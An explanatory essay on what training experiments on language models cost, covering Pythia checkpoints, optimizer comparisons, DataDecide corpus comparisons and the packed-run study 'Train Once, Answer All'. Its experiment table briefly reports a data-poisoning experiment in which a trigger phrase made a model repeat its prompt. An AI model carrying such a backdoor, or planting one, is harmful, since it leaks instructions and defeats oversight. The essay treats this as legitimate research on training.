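The runs support the second explanation, since changing the head's learning rate moved the peak and halving the warmup didn't. The warmup could still have a smaller effect on the peak, because the team saved checkpoints only at powers of two in this part of training and could have missed a shift smaller than a factor of two. The shorter warmup did narrow the early gap between the probe and the predictions.

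Training stopped at step 4,769 of a planned 143,000, when the losses of the four models differed by at most 0.06. The learning rate was still within 0.2% of its peak, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have performed equally well after the full schedule. The team also trained a fifth model with a 5,720-step warmup but had to leave it out of the comparison because the run ended before the warmup did.

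Repeating the four conditions with Pythia-1B up to step 2,000 would take about 270 A100-hours, or 810 with three seeds per condition (calculated). This would test the result in a model whose output head holds a much smaller share of the parameters.

Questions about optimizers are harder to study with public language models because the Pythia models all used Adam. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* therefore combined Pythia's checkpoints with 139 new training runs on small image classifiers. In the main set, each of five architectures was trained with six configurations, including Adam and several versions of plain gradient descent (SGD). Other runs varied the seed, momentum, weight decay or learning-rate schedule.

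Most runs lasted 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, on one Nvidia RTX A6000. The median run time ranged from 12 minutes for the simplest architecture to 38 minutes for the slowest, so the 30 runs in the main set would take about 11 GPU-hours (calculated).

One of the study's measures is the share of weights whose latest movement has the same sign as their net movement over the next five passes. Random signs would give 0.5. The team compared optimizers on one vision transformer at equal training loss, because some optimizers train faster than others. Weights kept their direction most often with SAM, an optimizer that looks for regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. They usually kept it less often with Adam than with plain SGD. A study of Pythia alone could not have shown that this property depends on the optimizer.

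Most combinations had only one seed, and the learning rates differed between optimizers, so some of the differences may be due to chance or to the learning rate. Training all 30 combinations with two more seeds would have taken only another 22 GPU-hours. The ranking of optimizers may also differ for language models, which usually see most of their text only once.

### Changing the data from the first step

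To plan their experiment on early training data, Chen and colleagues trained small models (160 million parameters), varying only the order of the text. Some examples exercised the whole process of looking something up earlier in a passage, and others concentrated on finding the matching token. Putting the first kind before the second worked better than mixing them or reversing the order. This order improved predictions of mathematics and code but not of web text.

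They also used a pilot study to decide when to return to ordinary data. They fixed the schedule before starting the 100-billion-token run, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the result. The small models helped them choose the intervention, but the long run was still necessary.

A change to the whole data mixture leaves even less room for savings. Developers usually compare corpora in small models and then train one large model on the winner, so they never find out whether the runner-up would have done better. Comparing existing models doesn't help much, because they also differ in architecture and optimizer. *DataDecide* trained the missing comparisons:

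| Part of the design | Amount |
|---|---|
| Corpora | 25, made from popular collections by mixing, filtering and removing duplicates or subjects |
| Model sizes | 14, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters |
| Seeds | 3 per corpus and size |
| Models in total | 1,050 |
| Checkpoints | More than 30,000 |
| Training length | 100 tokens per parameter |

To reduce compute, the team stopped the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through training, except at 1 billion parameters. This halved the compute for three seeds at each of the other 13 sizes.

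*DataDecide* measures compute with the 6ND rule instead of in GPU-hours. At Pythia-1B's training speed, one 1-billion-parameter model would take about 1,610 A100-hours to train. All 75 would take about 121,000 A100-hours, which would cost $355,000 at the price derived earlier (calculated). The smaller models would add to this cost.

The result is a public set of data comparisons that other researchers can extend by training only small models. For several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, small experiments correctly predicted which of two corpora was better more than 80% of the time, using 0.01% of the larger model's compute. That is about ten minutes on one A100 per corpus, if such a small model ran as efficiently as Pythia-1B (calculated). The predictions used the probability a model gave to the right answer, rather than its accuracy. Eight methods that extrapolated a curve from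 several model sizes did no better than ranking the corpora by results at one size with the same compute.

Intermediate checkpoints predicted the ranking of the corpora as well as finished models that had used the same compute. The unfinished learning-rate schedule seems to matter less in this comparison because it affects every corpus.

Even training the large models doesn't settle every comparison. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds reached two percentage points for some corpora. With three seeds per corpus, the difference between the average scores of two such corpora has a standard error of about 1.6 points (calculated), so some of the apparent prediction errors may be noise in the large models' scores.

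### Several experiments in one run

Experiments that change only a small part of the training data can share one run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) combined ten experiments in a single run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model trained on 210 billion tokens over 100,000 steps, and the experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Repeats earlier work? | Result |
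|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 26M | No | The model answered 25% of questions about them correctly |
| Mathematical reasoning problems | 180M | No | Accuracy rose, even on some problems with more steps than those in training |
| Benchmark questions with answers | 106M | Yes | Scores were about 1 point too high after 4 repetitions and 19 after 144 |
| Secret strings | 246M | Yes | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize |
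| Passages never shown word for word | 1.1B | Yes | The model still completed 74.4% of them exactly |
| Noise added to token vectors as a watermark | 210M | No | A test could detect it, especially in text seen late in training |
| Poisoned conversations | 235M | Yes | A trigger phrase made the model repeat its prompt |
| Forgetting of single batches | 19M | Yes | Much of the benefit from a batch soon disappeared |
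| News articles for research on unlearning | 152M | No | None reported |
| Replacement text from the same corpus | 1.5B | No | None reported |

The experiments can share a run because most outcomes concern a small set of items. For example, researchers can compare questions the model saw four times with questions it never saw, and the other nine experiments affect both groups in much the same way.

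In the experiment on invented facts, a program also adjusted the data during training. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and changed how often they appeared in the next stretch of text. The measure ended at 0.05, below its target of 0.08.

Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their model with the same initial weights, data order and learning rate as Ai2's original, except for the changes their experiments required. After 90,000 steps, they lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the control, they took Ai2's public checkpoint from step 90,000 and finished training it in the same way on unchanged data, which took a tenth as many steps as training a control from scratch.

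The experiments barely affected the rest of the model. Validation loss was 2.6100 with them and 2.6088 without. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments hadn't touched, accuracy was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

All five replications reproduced the earlier findings. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experimental designs on a newer architecture, so the agreement is in the conclusions, not the exact numbers. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The trigger phrase worked even in the smallest, but only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve the reasoning problems.

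The main run took 15 days on eight H100 chips, or 2,880 H100-hours. At $2 per hour, that costs about $5,800, compared with $58,000 for ten separate runs (calculated). At Ai2's published training speed, the run would take only about 1,050 H100-hours. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that a comparable 7-billion-parameter run would need several weeks on 128 H100s. Even two weeks would use 43,000 H100-hours and cost $86,000.

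### Testing for interference

Several experiments can validly share a training run only if they don't change each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same probability distribution regardless of which others are present. Checking every combination of ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, even with only one seed per combination.

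They instead tested for interference with short branches:

1. Load the public OLMo 2 checkpoint from step 100,000, with its optimizer state.
2. Train for 100 steps with data from experiment *j* replacing about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcome of every experiment, not just *j*.
4. Repeat for each experiment, and once with all of them together.

The effect of experiment *j* on outcome *i* is then

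Yᵢ(with *j*) − Yᵢ(with none)

When *i* and *j* differ, this should be close to zero. To judge how close, they measured how much each outcome fluctuates over 2,000 steps of ordinary training. Ten such branches would take about 29 H100-hours at the main run's speed, or 1% of the main run's compute (calculated).

They first applied the test to benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect a strong interaction. When they applied it to the experiments, they found no significant interaction. The results were similar at step 1,000,000 and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models.

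The test would miss an interaction that builds up over thousands of steps. It also can't be used for the experiment on passages never shown word for word, because those passages must be absent from the whole run. The checkpoint has already been trained on them, so leaving them out for another 100 steps changes almost nothing. The successful replications are therefore important additional evidence, but the new experiments have no separate runs to compare with.

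### When packing fails

Interventions that target similar behaviour shouldn't share a training run. If one experiment adds ARC-Easy answers and another adds ARC-Challenge answers, each will raise the other's score. Interventions can also interact in less obvious ways, since, as Bordt and Pawelczyk point out, which texts a model memorizes may depend in complex ways on the rest of its training data.

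Large changes are also a problem. In the short branches, replacing 5% of the text with one experiment's data slightly raised the validation loss, a sign that the change had begun to affect the whole model. Bordt and Pawelczyk didn't establish how many experiments can share one training run.

A model has one architecture, one overall data mixture and one set of initial weights, so comparing two architectures, mixtures or initializations takes at least two runs. Experiments also need separate runs when they measure a property of the whole model, such as its average loss, because every experiment in a shared run may affect it.

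All the experiments in a run also share its seed. If that run memorizes unusually well, several results will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing items within the run won't reveal the error. Three packed runs with different seeds would take about 8,600 H100-hours (calculated), less than a third of the compute for ten separate single-seed runs.

### Rare outcomes and late abilities at large scale

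The remaining questions take a lot of compute because neither small models nor packing helps. Suppose a harmful tendency develops in one run in ten, but only in models with 12 billion parameters and only near the end of training. It would never appear in small models. Each packed run would still give only one chance to see it, and stopping early would save little compute.

Having a 95% chance of seeing such an outcome at least once takes 29 complete runs. The table gives the compute for this and some related studies, calculated from Pythia's training times and a price of $2.94 per A100-hour.

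| Question | Complete runs | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a one-in-ten outcome occur at 2.8 billion parameters? | 29 | 413,000 | $1.2 million |
| Does it occur at 12 billion parameters? | 29 | 2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Does a one-in-100 outcome occur at 2.8 billion parameters? | 299 | 4.3 million | $12.5 million |
| Does early data affect a late ability at 12 billion parameters? (three seeds with each version of the data) | 6 | 434,000 | $1.3 million |

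These figures cover only 300 billion tokens per run, far fewer than current models use. Repeating the first training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 29 times would take about 28 million H100-hours, or $57 million at $2 per hour.

Branching could reduce the compute needed if the outcome depends on chance events late in training. Twenty-nine branches from the midpoint of one Pythia-12B run would take half the compute of 29 full runs. But if the initial weights or early data determine the outcome, all the branches will probably turn out the same way, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the outcome never occurs.

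Several groups could also share the compute by running their own experiments within the same 29 runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried this on a small scale by letting another research group design the replacement-text experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments. In a study of rare outcomes, every run would need the same added data, or the groups would have to assign it at random so that its effects could be separated from those of the seed. The added data would also have to leave the rare outcome unaffected, which is difficult to check when that outcome may occur only a few times.
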